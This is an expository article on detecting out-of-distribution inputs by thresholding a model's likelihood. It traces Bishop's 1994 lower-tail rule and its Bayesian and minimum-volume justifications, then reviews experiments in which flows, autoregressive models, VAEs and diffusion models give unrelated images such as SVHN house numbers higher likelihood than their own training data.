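# Detecting novel inputs by thresholding their likelihood, and why it fails on high-likelihood outliers

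## Densities, likelihoods and inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the training data. It is needed because most models have no way to decline an input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier with only two labels, cat and dog. It must pick one for a photograph of an airplane, and it may do so confidently if the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs. Software that screens photographs of the retina can likewise return a disease probability for a stray chest X-ray, a risk that the company VUNO addresses in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). In one trial in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*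 (2026), a radiology model identified an apple as a prosthesis.

The model's own confidence is a weak safeguard. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type whose output is piecewise linear in the input, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else", but this requires training examples for that label. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble those examples, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two original classes.

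The lower-tail threshold is a rule for detecting novel inputs that needs no examples of them. It fits a density to the training inputs and flags any new input whose density falls below a cut-off. The rule is usually credited to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. It can fail because image models often give unrelated images a higher density than their own training images, and the rule then accepts the unrelated images.

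### Density and probability

A density is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Its density is 2 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, because the total probability must be 1 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that the number lands between 0.1 and 0.2 is the density times the width of that interval, or 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The density at the single point 0.15 is also 2, although the probability of hitting exactly 0.15 is zero, so the value of a density at a point is not a probability and can exceed 1.

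The support of a distribution is the region where its density is above zero, here the interval from 0 to 0.5. The support can be much larger than the region where most data fall. The bell curve's support is the whole number line, yet about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Many image models give every image a density above zero, so no image is outside their support, and a detector has to use a cut-off above zero.

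In the literature on this problem, an input's likelihood is the density that a fitted model assigns to it. Statisticians more often use the word for the same quantity as a function of the model's parameters. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, one of the papers that reported the reversed rankings, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) use the word even for inputs from a different distribution than the training data, but warn that the value can't be interpreted as a probability.

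Images make these values unwieldy. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If each of the 3,072 were an independent copy of the number in the example above, the density of every possible image would be 2 multiplied by itself 3,072 times, a figure with 925 digits. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood, and often report it in bits per dimension:

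$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Lower means more likely. The example comes out at −1, and negative values are perfectly legal for densities. For ordinary pixels, which take one of 256 values, a model that considered all values equally probable would score 8.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the unit in terms of compression. The average negative log-likelihood, in bits, is the average length of the data after compression by an ideal lossless compressor built on the model. A Glow network that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on small photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out photographs of the same kind. That is about 10,600 bits per image, against 24,576 for the raw pixels. Dividing by $D$ makes large differences in density look small. A gap of 0.01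 bits per dimension between two images of this size means that one has nearly 1.8 billion times the density of the other.

Pixels bring a complication of their own, because they are whole numbers and a density describes continuous quantities. A continuous model could put ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers and push its likelihood up without limit. The usual cure is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Theis and colleagues show why this works. Write $q$ for the model's density, $u$ for the noise, and $Q(x)$ for the probability that $q$ gives to the unit cube above the original image $x$. Then

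$$\int_{[0,1)^D} \log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1)^D} q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \log Q(x).$$

The average log-density of the noisy image cannot exceed the log-probability of the original, so a model can no longer inflate its likelihood with spikes in its density. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the noise also makes the likelihoods of continuous models comparable to those of models that assign probabilities directly to integer pixel values.

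### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution is its average negative log-density under itself, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. A number that falls uniformly between 0 and 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit; between 0 and 4, where the density is 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits. The KL divergence compares two distributions. It is the average of $\log p(x)/q(x)$ over draws from $p$, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ agree. Adding the two gives an identity that governs how these models learn:

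$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the training data, $q$ is the model and $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$. Training lowers an estimate of the left side computed on the training inputs. The entropy depends only on $p$, so any reduction in the left side is an equal reduction in the KL divergence.

Every average in the identity is taken over draws from $p$. Inputs from elsewhere affect training only through the requirement that the total probability be 1, which is a loose constraint in high dimensions. Theis and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture that gives 1% of the probability to a good model and 99% to white noise. Compared with the good model alone, the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits. Over 3,072 dimensions that is 0.002 bits per dimension, even though 99 of every 100 images drawn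 from the mixture would be noise. A model can therefore have a good average likelihood on familiar data and still put most of its probability elsewhere.

### Outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

An outlier is a rare draw from the same distribution as the rest of the data, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues give the example of a distribution of cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, would be an outlier, and a dog would be OOD.

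Authors use "novelty" and "anomaly" differently, and each word can refer to a rare familiar thing or to a foreign one. Ruff and colleagues mention that some authors reserve "anomaly" for the dog and "novelty" for a breed that did not exist before, but they use "anomaly" for all of these because they consider the detection methods essentially the same. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes the two terms and gives a zebra among horses as its example of an anomaly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a novelty as anything that belongs to none of the training categories, which would include both the dog and the zebra.

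Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. Under that definition, a density threshold is correct by construction if the true density is known. It is not guaranteed to detect OOD inputs, because they come from a second distribution, which can place samples where the first is dense. Such a sample is usually called a "high-likelihood outlier", using "outlier" in the looser sense of an OOD input, and its likelihood is as high as that of training data, or higher.

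### How models yield a likelihood

A kernel density estimate centres a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every training point and averages the bumps. The estimated density at a new point is the height of that average. This works well in a few dimensions but badly in many. When Theis and colleagues tested it on image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, the estimate stayed far from the true log-likelihood even with very many samples.

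A normalizing flow learns an invertible map $f$ that carries each input $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$, chosen so that the mapped training data follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term on the right, the latent term, is the log-density of the mapped point under the simple distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 2x$ spreads the interval from 0 to 0.5 evenly over 0 to 1. The latent density is 1 and the stretch is 2, so the density of $x$ on the original interval is $1 \times 2 = 2$. Glow, a flow that appears often in this literature, is a stack of many simple layers. Its coupling layers leave half of the numbers unchanged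 and use them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. This keeps the map invertible and makes each coupling layer's contribution to the volume term a simple sum.

Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN process an image one value at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values, given the previous values. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities assigned to its actual values. This likelihood is exact and is a probability rather than a density.

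Variational autoencoders generate a short hidden code and then an image given that code. The likelihood is an integral over all possible codes, which takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, so users rely on a lower bound or an estimate from samples. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, and they can also provide a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021). *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points to a mismatch between the Gaussian noise used in training and the uniform noise used in evaluation, which worsens the measured likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks out of their comparisons because how to evaluate the likelihood of these models was an open problem.

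### Image sets and detection scores

Most experiments fit a model to one public image set, then compare the likelihoods of held-out images from that set with those of images from another. Five sets are used often.

| Image set | Contents | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| FashionMNIST | clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale | 28 × 28 = 784 |
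| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles, ten classes | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| SVHN | colour photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| CelebA | colour photographs of celebrities' faces | 3,072 when shrunk to match SVHN |

The false alarm rate of a detector is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. A stricter cut-off raises both. Many papers, including that of Yang and colleagues, instead treat familiar inputs as the "positive" class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector lets through. Li and colleagues use this convention to report their tests of 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed. With scores based on the classifier's confidence, more than 60% of the OOD images also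 passed on average. In the terms used here, that is a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate below 40%.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all cut-offs. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more novel than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, a detector with a perfect AUROC can still misclassify inputs if its cut-off is poorly chosen. One of VUNO's detectors for non-retinal images reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data from new sources, but at one resolution it classified only 98.5% of those images correctly with a cut-off fixed in advance.

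An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks outliers and normal inputs in the wrong order more often than not. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, with plain likelihood as the score, had an AUROC of 0.998 against SVHN but only 0.165 against MNIST. In roughly five of six random pairs, the MNIST digit therefore had a higher likelihood than the item of clothing. Reversing the score would raise the MNIST AUROC to 0.835 but lower the SVHN AUROC to 0.002.

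## Bishop's 1994 rule: reject inputs of low density

In the early 1990s it was hard to show that a trained neural network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and this kept networks out of many industrial applications. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as one source of unreliable outputs. He examined how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and proposed a procedure for measuring novelty.

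The demonstration concerned oil pipelines. Offshore wells produce oil mixed with water and gas, and separating the three at sea is expensive, so some operators send the mixture ashore through a "multiphase" pipeline. They need to know how much oil is flowing. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) gives two uses for this figure, managing the reservoir and accounting for the oil when it changes hands. Building a model from physics is often impractical for problems of this type, but a network can learn from labelled examples. If the flow later takes a form that the examples did not include, the network still returns an oil fraction that looks like any other.

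The density of the training inputs matters here because of how networks learn. Suppose a network $y(x)$ learns to predict a quantity $t$ by least squares. With plenty of data, training minimises

$$\int \mathbb{E}\big[(y(x)-t)^2 \mid x\big]\; p(x)\,dx$$

where $p$ is the density of the training inputs. Each error counts in proportion to $p(x)$. Where $p(x)$ is close to zero, the network can be badly wrong at almost no cost to the total, so training does little to correct it. A good average error on test data is also weak evidence about such regions, since few test inputs fall there. The output at a low-density input may still be right, if the network happens to extrapolate well. The output at a high-density input may still be wrong, if $t$ is noisy.

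Bishop wanted to flag inputs for which the network's estimate might be unreliable, which is slightly different from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A rare but genuine flow pattern has a low density, and flagging it is useful for Bishop's purpose because the network has seen few similar examples. For an OOD detector, the same flag is a false alarm. An OOD detector should also reject readings from an unfamiliar source that fall in the middle of the training data, but the network can still estimate oil content from them as long as the relation between readings and oil content is unchanged.

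### The rule in four steps

In its common form, the lower-tail threshold works as follows:

1. Fit a density $\hat p$ to the training inputs. Labels play no part.
2. Compute $\log \hat p(x)$ for a set of held-out inputs, which come from the same source but had no influence on the fit.
3. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%, and set the cut-off so that 5% of the held-out scores lie below it.
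4. Compute $\log \hat p(x)$ for each new input. Flag the input if the value is below the cut-off and accept it otherwise.

The second step needs held-out inputs because a fitted density is usually higher at the inputs it was fitted to than at new familiar inputs. In a kernel density estimate, for example, each training point adds a bump centred on itself, which raises the density there. A cut-off based on training scores would therefore be too high and would flag more than 5% of new familiar inputs.

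Suppose the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ distinct held-out scores. A new in-distribution input's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among them, so the chance of a false alarm is $k/(n+1)$. With 999 held-out inputs and $k=50$, this is exactly 5%. The rate for a particular held-out set varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, or 2.2 points with 99 inputs and $k=5$. This guarantee on the average rate holds for any $\hat p$, even one that fits the data badly.

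The detection rate has no such guarantee. In *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, Tax and Duin (1999) note that, for a related detector, they can estimate from the training set how many familiar objects the detector will reject, but they would need assumptions about the outliers to estimate how many of those it will accept.

### A choice between two sources

One assumption about novel inputs turns the rule into the best possible decision. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, credit Bishop with treating detection as a choice between two sources, one familiar and one novel. Let $p$ be the density of familiar inputs, $p_{\text{novel}}$ the density of novel ones, and $\alpha$ the share of inputs that are novel. By Bayes' rule,

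$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{novel}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)}.$$

If a missed novelty and a false alarm are equally costly, the best policy is to flag $x$ whenever this probability exceeds one half, which happens when

$$p(x) < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{novel}}(x).$$

Nobody knows $p_{\text{novel}}$, so Bishop suggested replacing it with a constant $c$. Zhang and Wischik explain this as the intuition that novel inputs are spread over a large area. The right-hand side then becomes a fixed number, $\alpha c/(1-\alpha)$, and the rule rejects $x$ when $p(x)$ falls below this lower-tail threshold.

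Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The constant density of novel inputs is $c = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one input in ten is novel, the cut-off density is $0.1 \times 0.05 / 0.9 \approx 0.0056$. The normal density falls to this value at about 2.92 on either side of zero, so the rule flags every input farther out.

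| Input $x$ | Density $p(x)$ | Probability that $x$ is novel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 9.3% |
| 2.92 | 0.0056 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 98% |

On the same data, a cut-off at the 5% quantile corresponds to a density of 0.058, and the rule flags inputs beyond 1.96. It catches 80% of novel inputs, against 71% for the Bayes cut-off, but its false alarm rate is 5% instead of 0.35%. If one input in ten is novel, the 5% cut-off misclassifies 6.5% of all inputs and the Bayes cut-off 3.2%. The 5% cut-off would be the Bayes decision if 54% of inputs were novel, or if 10% were novel and a miss were 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

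The constant also depends on a choice of bounds, because a uniform density can integrate to 1 only over a bounded region. If the novel inputs in the example range from −100 to 100, $c$ is ten times smaller and the boundary moves out from 2.92 to 3.63. The novel density is zero outside the bounds, so an input of 11 in the original example would strictly count as familiar, but users of the rule flag it anyway.

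Smyth had to make this choice for a fault monitor in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, written at about the time of Bishop's paper. Smyth gave data of unknown origin a flat density over a bounded range of feature values, but conceded that choosing such a density is basically ill-posed. A designer who knows more in advance about the possible feature values can set tighter bounds, which raise the density and therefore the cut-off, making the detector more sensitive. Smyth also found picking a threshold by hand problematic, and saw an advantage in stating a density and a prior for the unknown data, because Bayes' rule then supplies the threshold.

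For images, the uniform assumption gives a strangely lenient cut-off. A uniform distribution over all colour images of 32 by 32 pixels assigns each image 8 bits per dimension. If one input in ten is novel, the Bayes rule flags an image only when the model assigns it more than 8.001 bits per dimension. Held-out photographs averaged only 3.46 under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow network, so an image could be far less likely than a typical photograph and still pass. The cut-off is this lenient because nearly every image drawn uniformly at random looks like static, and detecting static doesn't require a stricter one.

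In practice, the quantile of held-out scores gives a much stricter cut-off. A cut-off of 4 bits per dimension, for example, would give the Bayes decision for uniformly distributed novel images only if they outnumbered familiar ones by $2^{12{,}288}$ to one, or if missing a novel image were worse than rejecting a familiar one by the same factor. So for images, the uniform assumption can justify at most the order in which the rule ranks inputs, not the position of a realistic cut-off.

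### The smallest region that holds the data

The argument for ranking inputs by density does not depend on $\alpha$. Let $A$ be the region where $p(x)$ is at least $t$, with $t$ chosen so that $A$ holds 95% of the probability. No other region holding 95% has a smaller volume, so statisticians call $A$ a minimum-volume set.

To see why, let $B$ be any other region that also holds 95% of the probability. Turning $A$ into $B$ means removing the part of $A$ outside $B$ and adding the part of $B$ outside $A$. These two parts hold the same probability. The density is at least $t$ throughout the removed part and below $t$ throughout the added part, so the added part must have at least as much volume. For the standard bell curve, $A$ is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The interval from −3.09 to 1.65 also holds 95%, but its length is 4.74.

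If novel inputs are uniformly distributed over the input range, the chance that a detector misses one is the volume of the region it accepts divided by the volume of the whole range. The density threshold accepts the smallest volume of any detector with a false alarm rate of 5%, so it misses the fewest novel inputs.

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, reach the same conclusion from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests. By the lemma, thresholding the ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p(x)$ gives the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate. If the numerator is constant, this amounts to thresholding $p(x)$.

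Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the uniform case again and extend it to AUROC. The extension follows because a ranking with the highest detection rate at every false alarm rate also has the largest area under the curve. In the worked example, the density ranking has an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible for any score.

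Järve and colleagues also ask when, in general, ranking inputs by density is optimal. First, $p_{\text{novel}}$ must be equal at any two points where $p$ is equal. Second, the ratio $p_{\text{novel}}/p$ must rise as $p$ falls, meaning that novel inputs become relatively more common where familiar ones are rarer. A uniform $p_{\text{novel}}$ meets both conditions, but so do some other densities. For example, if familiar data follow a standard bell curve and novel inputs follow a wider one with the same centre, the ratio grows with distance from the centre, so the density threshold is again the best detector.

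Novel inputs that bunch together can violate this condition. With the standard bell curve and the 5% cut-off at 1.96, the rule catches every novel input if they all fall between 3 and 4, but none if they all fall within 0.063 of zero. A detector that flagged only this central strip would catch all the inputs near zero, and its false alarm rate would also be 5%, because the strip holds 5% of the familiar data. But it would catch only 0.6% of novel inputs spread uniformly between −10 and 10. The familiar data are identical in all these cases, so no amount of familiar data can show which detector is better.

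Scott and Blanchard conclude that density thresholds can perform arbitrarily poorly when novel inputs are far from uniformly distributed and overlap substantially with familiar ones. They argue that most work on novelty detection had implicitly assumed a uniform distribution, and that the situations where this assumption makes thresholding optimal are extremely unlikely. They propose learning where novel inputs concentrate from unlabelled data that includes some of them.

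In *Outlier detection with partial information*, D'Alimonte and Cornford (2007) observed the effect of overlap in a one-dimensional simulation. They mixed draws from a known source and an unknown one, each with a two-peaked density. For the standard detector, they fitted a bell curve to labelled data from the known source and flagged new points at a confidence level of 0.1. Their benchmark was a classifier that used the true densities and proportions of both sources.

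The detector assigned about the right number of points to the known source when the two sources were far apart, but too many as they moved closer together. Some of the excess may come from fitting a single bell curve to a source with two peaks, but overlap alone is enough to produce the error. D'Alimonte and Cornford concluded more generally that data can look normal under a density without having come from it. The problem is not limited to images or deep networks, since their example involves neither.

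### Early detectors

Thresholding a density is older than Bishop's paper. Smyth attributes it to Aitchison, Habbema and Kay (1977) and to Dubuisson and Masson (1993). Later papers cite Bishop for the derivation as well as the rule. Zhang and Wischik, and also Järve and colleagues, trace the assumption that novel inputs have a constant density to the 1994 paper.

Smyth's fault detector, one of the better documented early systems, monitored the pointing mechanism of a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, part of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's spacecraft-tracking network. Every four seconds it summarised the sensor readings in 12 features, which a neural network used to distinguish normal operation from three known faults. Thousands of other faults were possible, each too rare to model separately, so Smyth added an "unknown" state with the flat density described above. Smyth modelled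 the density of familiar data as a mixture of ten bell curves, using only two of the 12 features because density models work poorly with many features when data are limited.

During one test, the monitor assigned data from between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state. The sensor record showed large transients of unknown origin in that period, so this was not the false alarm it had first appeared to be. The neural network alone had also detected an abnormality at that time, but had labelled it as one of the known faults. In further tests, Smyth left some known faults out of the network's training and then presented them to the monitor, which classified them as unknown in every case. These results are good, but the density covered just two features, which Smyth picked by hand and judged most sensitive to changes in the system. Faults plausibly push these features into ranges that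 normal operation rarely reaches, and a lower-tail threshold works well when they do.

Other early applications were in medicine. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled normal states with a mixture of bell curves that grew during training, and used it to detect epileptic seizures. To have fewer thresholds to choose by hand, they reused one from training as the boundary for novelty. Tarassenko, Hayton and Brady looked for masses in mammograms. Tax and Duin cite that work when they describe density thresholds as the most common method for cases where designers can assume nothing about the outliers.

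Tax and Duin's method finds the smallest sphere that contains all or most of the training data, without first estimating a density. To allow for other shapes, it can first map the data into a space with more dimensions, using a function whose width the user sets. At very small widths, the result is similar to a kernel density estimate.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, explicitly assumed that anomalies are not concentrated. They showed how this assumption leads to the problem of finding regions of high density, which they then treated as a classification problem. As Scott and Blanchard describe the approach, one can generate artificial points uniformly over the space and train a classifier to separate them from the familiar data. This makes the uniform assumption concrete, since these random points are the classifier's only examples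 of novelty.

None of these detectors flags an input for having abnormally high density. If novel inputs are uniformly distributed, there is no reason to, because the probability that an input is novel falls as its density rises. In the worked example, that probability is lowest at zero, the peak of the bell curve, where it is 1.4%.

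## Experiments in which unfamiliar images receive higher likelihood

Bishop's rule still had advocates in 2017, when it came up in a panel discussion at a workshop on Bayesian inference. The following year, Nalisnick and colleagues tested its premise on neural generative models. They trained one Glow network on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on FashionMNIST clothing. They then used each network to score held-out images of the kind it was trained on and images of the same size from an unrelated dataset, which they expected to be less likely. The scores below are in bits per dimension, so lower means more likely.

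| Glow trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Unrelated images | Constant image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The unrelated images received higher likelihood in both cases. House numbers needed 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than held-out photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. This gap corresponds to a density ratio of about $10^{994}$. The MNIST digits needed 1.125 fewer bits per dimension than the clothing, or 882 fewer bits per image.

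Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the house numbers also received higher likelihood than the training photographs. The average likelihoods of the training and test photographs differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension, or 240 bits per image. The histograms show the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images aren't responsible for the higher average. Stopping the training earlier wouldn't have helped, since house numbers had higher likelihood throughout. The network was smaller than the original Glow, but it scored close to the original on CIFAR-10 (3.46 against 3.35 bits per dimension), so it was a reasonably good model by the usual measure.

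The CIFAR-10 network is nevertheless a poor model of house numbers. A Glow network trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, about 1,020 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 network. A lower-tail threshold can't detect this difference, because it compares a new image's likelihood only with those of familiar images under the same model.

Constant images received far higher likelihoods than any of the real image sets in the table. A uniform mid-grey square scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 network, and a black one scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST network. Earlier work had already noted that generative models often give constant inputs the highest likelihood. Random pixels scored 15.773, which is above even the lenient Bayes cut-off of 8.001, so the rule would reject them.

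### More image sets and models

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with larger datasets. Glow trained on CelebA gave the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes) than to ImageNet. The gap was very large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

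The reversal also occurred with RealNVP, an earlier flow, and with PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on both pairs in the table. These models compute likelihood in quite different ways, so the use of invertible networks can't fully explain the reversal. Averaging five Glow networks made almost no difference, and a Glow restricted to constant volume changes still assigned house numbers the higher likelihood.

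When the two sets were swapped, the rule ranked them correctly. A Glow network trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Lee and colleagues had seen a related asymmetry in classifiers, where unfamiliar inputs were much harder to detect with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on SVHN.

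Other groups reached similar results at about the same time. *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection* (Choi and Jang, 2018) independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal for Glow. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich) both found that PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, was not a reliable outlier detector. Hendrycks et al. reduced the problem for CIFAR-10 and SVHN by showing the model some outliers during training, but this gives up the main advantage of thresholding likelihood, which is that it needs no examples of novel inputs.

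Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that these models never generate house numbers, even though they assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied the same puzzle by searching for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, depending on the noise level. The usual sampling methods don't produce such images, and the training data contained none.

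### What happens to the detector

Average likelihoods don't directly show how well a threshold separates two image sets, because sets with different averages can still overlap. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) measured the AUROC of the one-sided rule on six pairs of image sets, all at 32 by 32 pixels. Their autoregressive models were PixelCNN++ and, for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), the related PixelSNAIL. They also tested variational autoencoders with hidden codes of 64 or 512 numbers, and a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels.

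| Familiar images | Novel images | Autoregressive | Autoencoder (64 / 512) | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.03 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.77 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.72 |

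If the AUROC is far below 0.5, a cut-off with few false alarms can catch only a small share of the novel images. The detection rate can't fall as the false alarm rate rises, so if a cut-off with 5% false alarms catches a share $t$ of the novel images, the area under the curve is at least $0.95t$. With an AUROC of 0.16, $t$ is at most about 17%. With the Gaussian's 0.02, it is at most about 2%, less than the 5% that flagging one image in twenty at random would catch on average.

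With autoregressive models, the rule did work in both directions on CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces. Its AUROC was 0.88 when the photographs were familiar and 0.82 when the faces were. So unfamiliar images don't always receive higher likelihood, and the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN doesn't extend to every pair. Both values are still well short of perfect separation, and neither guarantees a high detection rate at a strict cut-off.

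The Gaussian column is probably the most informative. A Gaussian captures only the average of each pixel and how pixels vary together, yet it fails on the same four pairs as the deep models and works on the same two. Very simple image statistics are therefore enough to make house numbers likely. This weakens the idea that the failure comes from something peculiar to deep networks, although they may still add errors of their own.

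Three of the four failures involve the same novel set, SVHN, so they are not independent evidence. The fourth is CIFAR-10 under a model of TinyImageNet, and both are varied collections of photographs. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, question whether a detector trained on one such collection should reject another. They see no meaningful boundary in content between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph from the other collection still counts as novel under the definition of OOD used here, but few users would mind if a detector accepted it.

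Evidence from beyond these pairs suggests that the problem is not limited to house numbers, its best-known example. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) scored images with DenseFlow, an exact-likelihood flow. DenseFlow gave very high likelihoods to sketches, artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs close to ImageNet. It also gave synthetic images from sparsely populated parts of the data higher likelihoods than highly photorealistic ones.

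### Diffusion models and newer flows

Diffusion models produce much better images than the models of 2018, but Dauncey and colleagues report that the reversal also occurs in a denoising diffusion model. They describe this as the first such replication. They scored only one step of the model, the likelihood of a clean image given a slightly noisy copy, because the full lower bound took about a minute per image. This differs from the likelihood of the image itself, so their result leaves open whether the full score would behave better.

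Thresholding a diffusion model's lower bound on likelihood also fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) evaluated the bound over 1,000 steps and reported an AUROC of 0.091 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. The failure also occurs without a bound. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used continuous normalizing flows, which move an image smoothly to a point of random noise by following a learned velocity field. The change-of-variables formula then gives a likelihood rather than a lower bound, and the AUROC was 0.105. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reported 0.026 for a residual flow, another invertible network.

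| Familiar images | Novel images | Diffusion | Continuous flow | Residual flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.728 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

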